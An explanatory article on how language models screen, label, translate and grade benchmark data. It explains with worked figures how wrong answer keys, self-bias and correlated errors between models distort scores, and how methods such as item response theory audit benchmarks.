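# How reliable are benchmark labels, translations and answer checks made by language models?

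## What work do language models do on benchmark data?

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI systems, with a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the responses, so that researchers can compare systems. One of the best known, MMLU, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level. Technology executives cite their systems' MMLU scores to shareholders, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Most systems tested this way today are large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and produce text in response to a request.

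Language models now also help to build and mark the tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers that leading conferences published up to 2024. Developers used a language model to generate at least some of the questions in 31.2% of the benchmarks, and to mark at least some of the responses in 17.1%. Both shares are probably higher now.

### From a draft question to a score

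*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether misleading text can make a model wrongly answer questions it otherwise gets right. One draft question asks for the basic state minimum wage in Nebraska on January 1, 1997. The researchers took the answer key, which is the answer the benchmark treats as correct, from a public archive of wage records that gives $4.25 an hour for that date. They then added four wrong options: $5.15, which was the rate one year later; two rates from other years; and "Insufficient information". The question, options and key are parts of one item, which is a benchmark question with everything needed to score it.

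The tested model is the one whose ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It receives the question and the options without the answer key and returns a single letter. A program compares the letter with the key and gives a verdict of correct or incorrect. The program or model that does this job is called the grader. The score is the share of items with a correct verdict. The six models that the team tested averaged 47.9% on the 959 items of the main set when they were given no supporting text.

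An item can also come with a rationale, the written reasoning that accompanies an answer, a key or a verdict. For the Nebraska question, the rationale could be one sentence explaining that the record for that date lists $4.25 and that $5.15 belongs to the following year. In physics, it may be a full derivation. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, call the final answer that a response must match the "reference solution" and the derivation behind it the "worked solution". Only some benchmarks supply a worked solution.

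Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade because the grader only has to compare letters. If the Nebraska question had no options, a tested model might answer "$4.25", "4.25 dollars an hour" or a paragraph containing the figure, and the grader would have to recognize that these all give the same answer.

### The three jobs

One job developers give to models is screening and labelling. Screening means flagging items that may be faulty. Labelling means writing or approving the answer key, and the person or model that does it is the labeller. In practice the two often overlap. For *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 screened 612 items. It saw the question, the choices and the key, but not the answers of the twelve models in the study. It first picked its own answer and then rated the key as correct, as correct with an equally defensible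 alternative, or as ambiguous, wrong or outdated. It flagged 136 items. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined all the flags and upheld 125 of them.

Language models also translate benchmarks, many of which exist only in English, and can get through thousands of items quickly. *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (2026) had two models independently translate four English benchmarks into Kyrgyz and compared the two versions. Linguists and domain experts then reviewed all the examples. Other projects involve people much less, which can lower the quality. In a study of Icelandic benchmarks, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), raters found a clear difference in quality according to whether people had helped create, translate or verify the items. The translation prompt also needs some care, because a model may answer a benchmark question instead of translating it. The prompt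 in *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a Dutch project on models for government use, includes the line "The last question must not be answered."

Language models also check answers, and a model used this way is called a model judge. It receives the response with either the answer key or a list of criteria, and decides whether the response is correct. The alternative is a rule-based grader, a program that compares text or formulas by fixed rules. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, so model judges were still the exception in that period.

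### Three ways to be marked wrong

An "incorrect" verdict can have three causes, which Ansari and colleagues call model error, grader error and benchmark error, so a low score may not be due to the tested model alone. An invented example is the question "How many minutes are there in two and a half hours?", with 150 as the answer key.

- Model error: the tested model answers 130, and the grader rightly marks it wrong.
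- Grader error: the tested model answers "one hundred and fifty", and a grader that looks for digits marks it wrong.
- Benchmark error: the key says 250 by mistake, so the correct response 150 counts as wrong.

A benchmark error can also be in the question, for example when it leaves out a condition needed to reach the intended answer.

A problem in PHYBench, a physics benchmark, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P*. The tested model answered *P*/(3√6), and the answer key had √6*P*/18. These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by √6 gives the second, but the rule-based grader gave the response zero points.

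In a study by Ansari and colleagues, physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent failures on three benchmarks with questions from public sources to the grader or the benchmark, and only four to the model. The grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at these questions, so the proportion doesn't apply to the model's responses in general. Most cases on the two benchmarks with rule-based graders were grader errors. A model judge can recognize equivalent answers, but it can still reject a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. On the third benchmark, which also uses a model judge, 18 of the 22 cases were benchmark errors and three were grader errors.

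The physicists' definition of grader error covers only correct responses that the grader rejects, but graders also accept some wrong responses. When the answer key is wrong, any model that makes the same mistake as the labeller gets credit for it. An audit of rejected responses alone will miss both problems.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a screener works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty items that the screener flagged. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 50 are faulty, and a model flags 60.

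| | Truly faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is 30/60, or 50%, so half of the flags are false alarms. Recall is 30/50, or 60%, because the model missed 20 faulty items, which stay in the benchmark. Overall, the model was right about 30 + 920 = 950 items, or 95%, but a screener that flagged nothing would also be right about 950. When faults are rare, overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a screener finds them.

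*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compared language models with human judges at screening BLiMP, a collection of paired sentences that tests knowledge of English grammar. The models agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9 to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%. Only about 16% of the pairs that judge flagged were faulty, so one person's flags aren't a reliable standard either. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), automatic warning signals caught between two and four of the nine items that experts had labelled as flawed in a re-reviewed part of MMLU.

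A screener's precision is fairly easy to measure, because someone only has to read the items it flagged. Recall is harder to measure, because someone has to look through the items it passed to find out how many faults it missed.

### MisleadQA from candidates to release

Wang and colleagues began building MisleadQA with 1,100 candidate items. Scripts first checked the format, for instance that the options were distinct and that the question did not give away the answer. Every candidate passed these checks.

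Then two models that were not among the six tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, screened all 1,100 items. Astra had helped to word some of the texts, so the team ran it in a fresh session without that history. Each model applied six criteria, including whether the sources supported the facts and whether exactly one option was correct, and answered "pass", "fail" or "uncertain" with a short reason. A single "fail" was enough to flag an item, but an "uncertain" alone was not.

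Astra flagged 118 items and Opus flagged 239. Both screeners flagged 91 items, only about a third of the 266 that at least one of them flagged. Neither flagged any of the 400 minimum-wage items, but 75 of the 100 items about special conditions (such as a film's digital rather than Blu-ray release) had at least one flag.

A human reviewer inspected all 266 and recorded a reason for each decision.

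| Decision on flagged items | Items |
|---|---|
| Kept, problem not confirmed | 155 |
| Excluded | 64 |
| Marked for revision | 44 |
| Marked for further verification | 3 |
| Total | 266 |

These counts give the two models together a rough precision of 24% (64/266) if only the exclusions count as faulty, or 42% (111/266) if the items for revision and verification count as well. Either way, most flags did not lead to a confirmed problem, and the human reading saved many sound items from deletion.

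Recall was not measured in this stage, because nobody re-read the 834 items that neither model had flagged. The team later withheld the revision and verification cases and a few others, and released 984 items. About five in six of the released items had passed the screening without a human decision.

A later human audit went beyond the flagged items. Six annotators who had not helped to build the benchmark examined a sample of 150 items from the main set, with two annotators per item, and 149 passed. In the other item, it was unclear whether the Jamie Elliott in the question was the James Harry Elliott in the supporting texts. The annotators checked whether each text followed the intended design, but they saw the answer keys, consulted no outside material and were told to take the source facts as correct. They also did not fully assess the wrong options. If the archive had the wrong wage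 for Nebraska, or someone had copied it wrongly into the record, the item would still have passed. The 99.3% pass rate is therefore evidence about the wording of the items and does not measure how many keys are right. There is no particular reason to suspect the keys, though, because the authors had checked the facts against their sources during construction.

Having people check only the items that a model flags is a shortcut that dates back to at least 2023. *SafetyBench* (2023) sampled 100 questions on which GPT-4 agreed with the human answer and found 97 of them correct, which suggested that about 3% of such questions were faulty. After that, the team double-checked only the questions on which GPT-4 disagreed. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, used human checks for every item. Its automatic screening accepted 1,631 of 8,960 items, but two annotators divided up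 the entire set and inspected both the accepted and the flagged items. People have done similar work for other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of programming tasks.

### Why people hand over the work, and what can go wrong

Evaluators use language models as raters because expert ratings are expensive and hard to scale, while a model produces ratings quickly and cheaply, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out. NAAIMES, an international network of public AI testing bodies, makes a similar case in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), noting that automatic grading can handle large numbers of responses and applies the same procedure to every model. It also asks evaluators to validate the model judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

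Some questions are too hard for most annotators, so paying for more annotation doesn't always help. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, needed many experts to review each question, which is why Epoch AI's *Are AI Benchmarks Doomed?* describes it as a high-effort and expensive benchmark. CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, has 70 challenges. A model will give a verdict on all of them, but the physicists working with Ansari and colleagues got through only 56, for lack of people and expertise.

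A model used as a checker may fail on the same items as the model being tested, because models often give the same wrong answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this with three models on questions about images. When two models were both wrong by the benchmark's key, they had picked the same option in 64 to 74% of cases, against 26 to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers across items. Some of those options may be right, since keys contain mistakes, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports correlated errors, and finds them stronger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The best available checkers are therefore likely to make some of the same mistakes as the best models they test.

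Adding more checkers helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten model judges whose errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. A standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), gives the number of independent judges equivalent to *n* judges with correlation *r*. For these ten judges, it gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5.

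The medical audit in *From Small to Large* included 60 randomly chosen questions on which all twelve models had agreed with the answer key. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, flagged none of them. All 60 keys may well be correct, but if one were wrong, all twelve models would have made the same mistake as the labeller, and Claude Opus 5.5 might well have made it too. To find such an error, someone would have to work out the answer independently of the models, for instance from a current clinical guideline.

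## How does a model's mistake in the data reach the scores?

A wrong answer key gives credit to models that repeat the labeller's mistake, so the error in the scores depends on how many keys are wrong and how closely the tested models resemble the labeller.

### The score as a formula

Assume that each question has one correct answer and that the grader compares responses with the key without making mistakes of its own. Three numbers then determine the score:

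- *e* is the share of items with a wrong key.
- *a* is the tested model's accuracy on the items with a right key.
- *m* is the share of wrong-key items on which the tested model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

The items with a right key make up a share of 1 − *e* of the benchmark and contribute (1 − *e*)·*a* to the score. On the remaining items, the model gets a point only if it repeats the mistake in the key, so they contribute *e*·*m*. Together this gives:

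observed score = (1 − *e*)·*a* + *e*·*m*

A response that matches a wrong key can't be correct, so the model answers at most a share 1 − *m* of the wrong-key items correctly. Its true accuracy is therefore at most (1 − *e*)·*a* + *e*·(1 − *m*).

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 items and 100 of them have a wrong key (*e* = 5%). Models A and B both answer 95% of the other 1,900 items correctly. Model A rarely makes the labeller's mistakes (*m* = 0.1), while model B usually does (*m* = 0.8).

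| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points on items with a right key | 1,805 | 1,805 |
| Points for matching a wrong key | 10 | 80 |
| Observed score | 90.75% | 94.25% |
| Wrong-key items it could have right | up to 90 | up to 20 |
| Highest possible true accuracy | 94.75% | 91.25% |

B scores 3.5 points higher than A. But if A answered the other 90 wrong-key items correctly, A is the better model by at least 3.5 points. A may also have answered some of those 90 incorrectly, with wrong answers that differ from the key, so the scores alone don't show which model is better. A is certainly better than B if it answered more than 20 of the 100 wrong-key items correctly.

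If a model labels a benchmark and gets 5% of the answer keys wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score only 95%. The model that wrote the keys would score 100% if it gave the same answers again.

By the same formula, a model that trails another by one point in *a* must lead by (1 − *e*)/*e* points in *m* to get the same score. The required lead is 19 points when 5% of the keys are wrong and 99 points when 1% are. A small share of wrong keys is therefore unlikely to reverse a large gap between two models, but it can easily reorder models within a point or two of each other.

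### Unrelated errors and shared errors

If someone mistypes a few letters in the answer key, the tested models have no particular reason to make the same mistakes, so *m* is close to zero for any strong model. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model with 95% accuracy on the correctly keyed items scores about 90.25%, and one with 90% accuracy scores about 85.5%. Both scores are too low, but the models are still ranked correctly.

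A shared error is the same wrong answer given by two or more models. If a language model wrote the labels and a tested model tends to make the same errors, *m* can be high for that model and low for others. The tested model then gains points on mislabelled items by giving the same wrong answers as the labeller.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this with the stored MMLU answers of 71 models. The researchers used one strong model's answers at a time as the key and compared the resulting scores with those under the official key. Each model used as a labeller inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, which got no credit for being right where the labeller was wrong. A labeller weaker than the best tested models is therefore a poor choice for telling them apart.

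A model judge working without an answer key can also favour answers from models similar to itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine model judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which was marked against an answer key, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

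The effect extended beyond closely related models. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation, and the researchers note that proving the cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

### When a model writes and marks its own test

Self-bias is the advantage a model gains on test data or grades it produced itself. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The main task was translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, for which models have relatively little training text. Each model wrote 200 source texts per language, all three translated them, and the model that wrote the texts graded the translations.

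The researchers converted the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them over the four languages:

| Translations by | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark, and Claude came last on the other two. The study defines a model's self-bias as the rank it gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the other two models, so a negative value means that the model ranked itself more favourably than the others did. Self-bias was −0.55 for Claude (1.12 − 1.67), −0.29 for GPT and −0.26 for Gemini.

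To find out where the bias came from, the researchers replaced the model judge with MetricX, an independent program that rates translations, while the models still wrote the source texts. The bias shrank to −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT and −0.09 for Claude, so writing the test set gave each model some advantage, and also grading the translations increased it. But the two effects don't simply add together. When GPT only graded translations of texts that people had written, its bias was −0.44, larger than when it did both jobs.

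In languages that the models handle less well, each model used a narrow set of phrases. About 22% of Gemini's texts, for example, contained heavy repetition. Models did better on their own repetitive texts than other models did, which would explain why a model's own texts suit it. Choosing the most varied texts reduced this self-bias. When the source texts were in English, the self-bias was at most 0.15 ranks in either direction.

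This measurement has no neutral standard, since it relies on the other two models' rankings, which may also be biased. But three different winners on three benchmarks can't all be right. The bias did little harm when the gap in quality was large, since all three models ranked three weaker open models in the same order.

The score formula has no term for any advantage a model gains from writing the questions. If the questions suit the model that wrote them, its *a* rises even when every key is right, so auditing the keys would not reveal the problem.

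### A second answer key

Having another model rebuild the answer key is a simple way to see how much the scores depend on the labeller. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing Without Naming* for a test in which models read a definition and name the word. Qwen2.5-72B had compiled the acceptable answers for each definition. One item describes the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, and the intended word is "unilateralism". When Qwen2.5-72B took the test itself, it answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. This counted as a failure, but would have counted as a success if the labeller had also accepted "isolationism".

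Llama-3.1-70B rebuilt the answer lists for 299 of the English items. Its list was identical to Qwen's for 61% of them, and for another 28% it contained all of Qwen's answers plus some others. Rescoring the old responses with the new lists changed 5.4 to 7.4% of the failure labels, depending on the tested model. The new lists accepted a model's most frequent answer on 9 to 28% of the items it had originally failed, and this share was highest for the Llama models. The Chinese lists differed more. Only 29% were identical, and rescoring changed 17 to 26% of the failure labels.

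Longer lists make a test more lenient for every model, but that doesn't explain why Llama's relatives gained the most. It is less clear that the original key favoured Qwen's relatives. Under that key, Qwen models failed more often than Llama models of similar size (29.4% against 23.3% for the small ones), so any advantage was too small to put them ahead. The study's main finding held under both keys. Nobody established which key was better, so the comparison shows only how much the results depended on the choice of labeller.

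### How often do models make the same mistake?

The size of *m* depends on how often the tested model is also wrong on the items the labeller got wrong, and on how often their wrong answers match. If the model errs on half of these items and picks the labeller's answer in 60% of those cases, *m* is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

When two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that on MMLU this happened 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42% for 349 models, against about 13% by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know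 Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Even so, the value of 0.8 for model B in the example is high, because B would have to be wrong on at least 80 of the 100 items the labeller got wrong, and nearly always in the same way. That is plausible for a model closely related to the labeller, but most competitors will fall between A and B.

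More accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so using better models doesn't solve the problem. Goel and colleagues found this pattern among 130 models, even when comparing only models from different developers. A measurement from September 2026 also found many shared errors among accurate models. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses, so any two judges that were both wrong had made the same mistake. Each judge was right 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means that errors coincide only by chance and 1 means that they always coincide. The judges erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

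The reason for such a large factor is that accurate, independent judges would almost never be wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If two models are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

probability that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)·*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

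If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of items. A correlation of 0.56 between their errors adds 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 4.1 percentage points. Both would then be wrong on almost 4.8% of items, which is more than half of each judge's errors.

### Keeping only the items on which models agree

Developers sometimes clean a benchmark by keeping only the items on which several models agree, which removes many faults. Suppose two models check 1,000 draft answer keys, 100 of which are wrong. Each model approves all the right keys and 20% of the wrong ones. If the models' mistakes were independent, 4 wrong keys would pass both checks. If the mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, about 13 would pass (0.04 + 0.56 × 0.16 = 13%). Even then, the share of wrong keys would fall from 10% of the draft to about 1.4% of the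 approved keys.

But these 13 are the faulty keys that both models consider correct. The selection has removed every key that either model disputed, so nothing marks the remaining faults as suspicious, and a third model with similar weaknesses will probably approve many of them too. In the score formula, *e* is now much smaller, but *m* is higher for models that resemble the checkers. In practice, the selection will also remove sound items that one of the checkers found too hard.

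In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems. On 172 questions, all four gave the same answer and it contradicted the reference data. A developer who trusted unanimous answers would have put these 172 answers into the answer key.

A larger panel of models is less likely to agree fully on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 tested models got wrong according to the benchmark's key. All 37 chose the same wrong option on only one of these questions, and 36 did so on another six. Such agreement can also mean that the key is wrong, so if twelve models agree on an answer that contradicts an MMLU key, that is a good reason to check the key.

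Agreement between models is just as limited a check on grades. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen mark 996 short answers to school science questions. Measured against the official labels, GPT made 154 errors, DeepSeek 159 and Qianwen 169. All three were wrong on the same 89 answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about four.

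The models disagreed on another 155 answers. A teacher who reviewed only those disagreements would miss the 89 errors that all three models made, which are more than half of each model's mistakes. Voting would hardly have helped, since the counts imply that a majority of the three was wrong on 149 answers, only five fewer than GPT alone. Averaging their scores led to 156 errors. Some of the overlap may come from all three models using the same scoring criteria and pass mark.

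Asking one model several times is an even weaker check. Each of the three models was very consistent over three runs but wrong on 15 to 17% of the answers. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce an output and then check whether it met the original instruction. On a set of medical cases, the models that agreed more with their own earlier output also repeated more mistakes that physicians had confirmed. A model's approval of its own labels on a second reading is therefore very little evidence that they are correct.

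Some shared errors can be found without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is false. But the check only finds errors that involve a contradiction, so it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

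### How far do several model families help?

Benchmark developers can avoid some of these problems by using models from different companies or families (groups of related models from one company). This works best against self-bias. In the translation study, grading with an independent program reduced Claude's bias from −0.55 to −0.09. Developers can also leave the labeller and other models in its family out of the ranking, or report their scores separately.

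It works less well against shared errors. Besides Hossain and Gorbett's studies, two more compared pairs of models within and across families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mix of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images.

| Correlation of errors | Same family | Different families |
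|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chen | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The correlation is usually lower between models from different families, but most of it remains. In the example with 100 wrong keys, a drop in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the number that get past both checkers from about ten to eight. Gorbett and colleagues measured a smaller benefit when they read each verdict from the model's internal activity instead of its text. With one method, both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another, mixed pairs did slightly worse, accepting 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. The accuracy of the individual models mattered at least as much as whether they were related.

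Models of different ability share fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of much smaller open models. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five of the small models raised this to 3.8. But the small models are wrong more often. On one dataset, a majority vote of all eleven judges was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the eleven were right more often than the three, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

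Weaker models can easily outvote a stronger one. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from the 15 models. On average, the majority vote was 2 points less accurate than the group's best member on the easier questions and 10 points less accurate on the harder ones. When Chen compared only models of similar quality, three different models beat three attempts by the best one, but by only 2.7 points on average. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

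On some questions every model is wrong, so a vote among them cannot produce the correct answer. In a larger test by Chen, all 67 models, from 21 providers, missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, though a few of the answer keys for those problems could be wrong. When Chen asked 79 difficult science questions without answer options, every model failed on ten of them, whereas at least one model had answered each question correctly in the multiple-choice version. Labellers that have to write their own answers may therefore share more blind spots than multiple-choice results suggest.

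A second model family still helps people choose which items to check, since at least one model is wrong whenever two disagree. When the models agree, a person may catch more errors than another model would. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting differs from checking answer keys, and people share misconceptions too, but they are less likely than another model to share the first model's misconceptions.

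## How well do models find wrong answer keys?

A simple way to look for wrong answer keys is to have several strong models answer the questions and flag those where the models all give the same answer but the key differs. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December 1, 2026 preprint in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested this on MMLU.

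### Twelve models against the key

Yue and Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers could determine whether the key was right for 63 of these questions, and it was wrong for all 63.

One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as the import subtracts from net exports.

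The researchers measured recall against wrong keys that had been found independently by MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review. That review had corrected 85 of the keys in their comparison. The twelve models had unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the original keys.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision if the six unresolved keys are right | 63/69 | 91% |
| Precision if they are also wrong | 69/69 | 100% |
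| Recall on the 85 known errors | 34/85 | 40% |

Yue and Vance investigated the other 29 confirmed errors only because the models had flagged them, so those errors can't show how many the models miss and don't belong in the recall calculation. Including them would inflate recall to 63/114, or 55%.

If the models also catch 40% of the errors that nobody has listed yet, the 63 confirmed cases imply about 158 wrong keys, or 2.9% of the questions. The real number could be higher, because experts and models may both tend to find the obvious errors. In that case, the models would catch less than 40% of the less obvious ones.

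The models' shared answer was correct for 61 of the 63 questions with wrong keys. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a different option for the second. Replacing all 63 keys with the models' answers would therefore have left two questions faulty.

### The expert review behind the comparison

For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and 14 experts reviewed all 5,700. The experts first checked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct and whether the key listed that option. They also compared questions with their original sources where they could find them.

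More than 9% of the sampled MMLU questions had an error. The estimate for all of MMLU is lower, at 6.49%, because the subjects differ in size. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of 100 questions. Many errors came from copying. In college chemistry, for example, part of a multi-line question had sometimes become option A, and option D had disappeared. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without showing it.

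These experts did not always agree on which items were faulty. Three annotators labelled five of the subjects with the most errors. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, they scored 1.0 for formal logic but only 0.64 for human sexuality. Some of the 85 "known" errors in Yue and Vance's comparison may therefore be debatable, which would make the models' recall look worse than it is.

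Removing the faulty virology questions raised the scores of ten leading models from between 55% and 60% to between 86% and 93%. The effect on the ranking is harder to judge. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first, but it was 16th among all the models on a public leaderboard and first among only these ten. Within the ten, it rose from eighth place to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 sound questions were left, so the best and worst of the ten were just three questions apart.

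Gema and colleagues also asked models to find the errors, and the models of 2024 were bad at it. Without outside material, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, caught 49% of the faulty questions. When given passages from a search index, it caught 84%, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 28 out of 100, so most of its flags must have been false alarms. Models have improved greatly since then, and Yue and Vance's results are a better guide to current models.

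### Response statistics from many models

Requiring unanimity misses a wrong key whenever a single model dissents. Statistical methods instead use the whole pattern of right and wrong responses. On a sound item, models that do well on the rest of the benchmark should be more likely to match the key. If the key is wrong, the pattern often reverses, because strong models agree on the correct answer and are marked wrong, while weak models still sometimes match the key by guessing.

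In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used three statistics to flag items that may be faulty. They assumed that a benchmark measures one ability, as people do whenever they sum up a model in a single score. Models with more of that ability should then be more likely to get each item right, so no two items should be negatively correlated, except by chance. Two of the statistics measure how strongly an item correlates with the other items, and the third measures how strongly it correlates with the total score. Experts reviewed the items with low or negative values.

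Experts confirmed 84% of the items the method flagged on the best of nine benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier annotators had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Many of these were among the items that the method's three statistics ranked as most suspicious, but invalid questions quickly became rarer further down the list, and none of the statistics found them all. After GSM8K was revised, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from last in the ranking to second from the top.

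The statistics use only verdicts, so they can't show whether a fault lies in the question, the key or the grader. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab's post about the study, the correct answer is $4.00 but the grader accepts only "4". A sound item can also stand out because it needs a different skill from the rest of the benchmark.

#### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, describes each item by a curve. The curve gives the chance that a model matches the key, depending on the model's ability:

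chance of matching the key = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, with σ(−2) = 0.12, σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(2) = 0.88. The difficulty is the ability at which the curve is halfway between floor and ceiling, and the slope is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The floor is the chance that a very weak model's answer matches the key, which is about 25% with four options. The ceiling is the same chance for an arbitrarily strong model, and should be close to 100% if the key is right.

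Suppose an item has a floor of 25%, a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0. If its ceiling is 100%, better models are more likely to match the key, but if its ceiling is 0%, they are less likely to.

| Ability | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 0% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 34% | 22% |
| 0 (average) | 63% | 13% |
| 1 (strong) | 91% | 3% |

Suppose the weak model matches the key and the strong one doesn't. Under the rising curve, the probability of this outcome is 0.34 × 0.09, or about 3%. Under the falling curve, it is 0.22 × 0.97, or about 21%. The outcome is seven times as likely under the falling curve, which suggests that the key is wrong. Two models would be far too few in practice, but the same comparison works with a hundred.

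In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the responses of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask for the best of several responses, and three ask for facts or calculations. They first estimated each model's ability from the items that behaved normally. Then they fitted a rising curve and a falling curve to each item and ranked the items by how much better the falling curve fitted.

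The falling curve fitted better for 874 items, which the method flagged. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong label, not counting items with no single best answer. Of all 874, 81% either had a wrong label or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items that the method passed. But the method passed more than 18,000 items, so it missed about 550 faulty ones and caught about 710, a recall of only a little over half.

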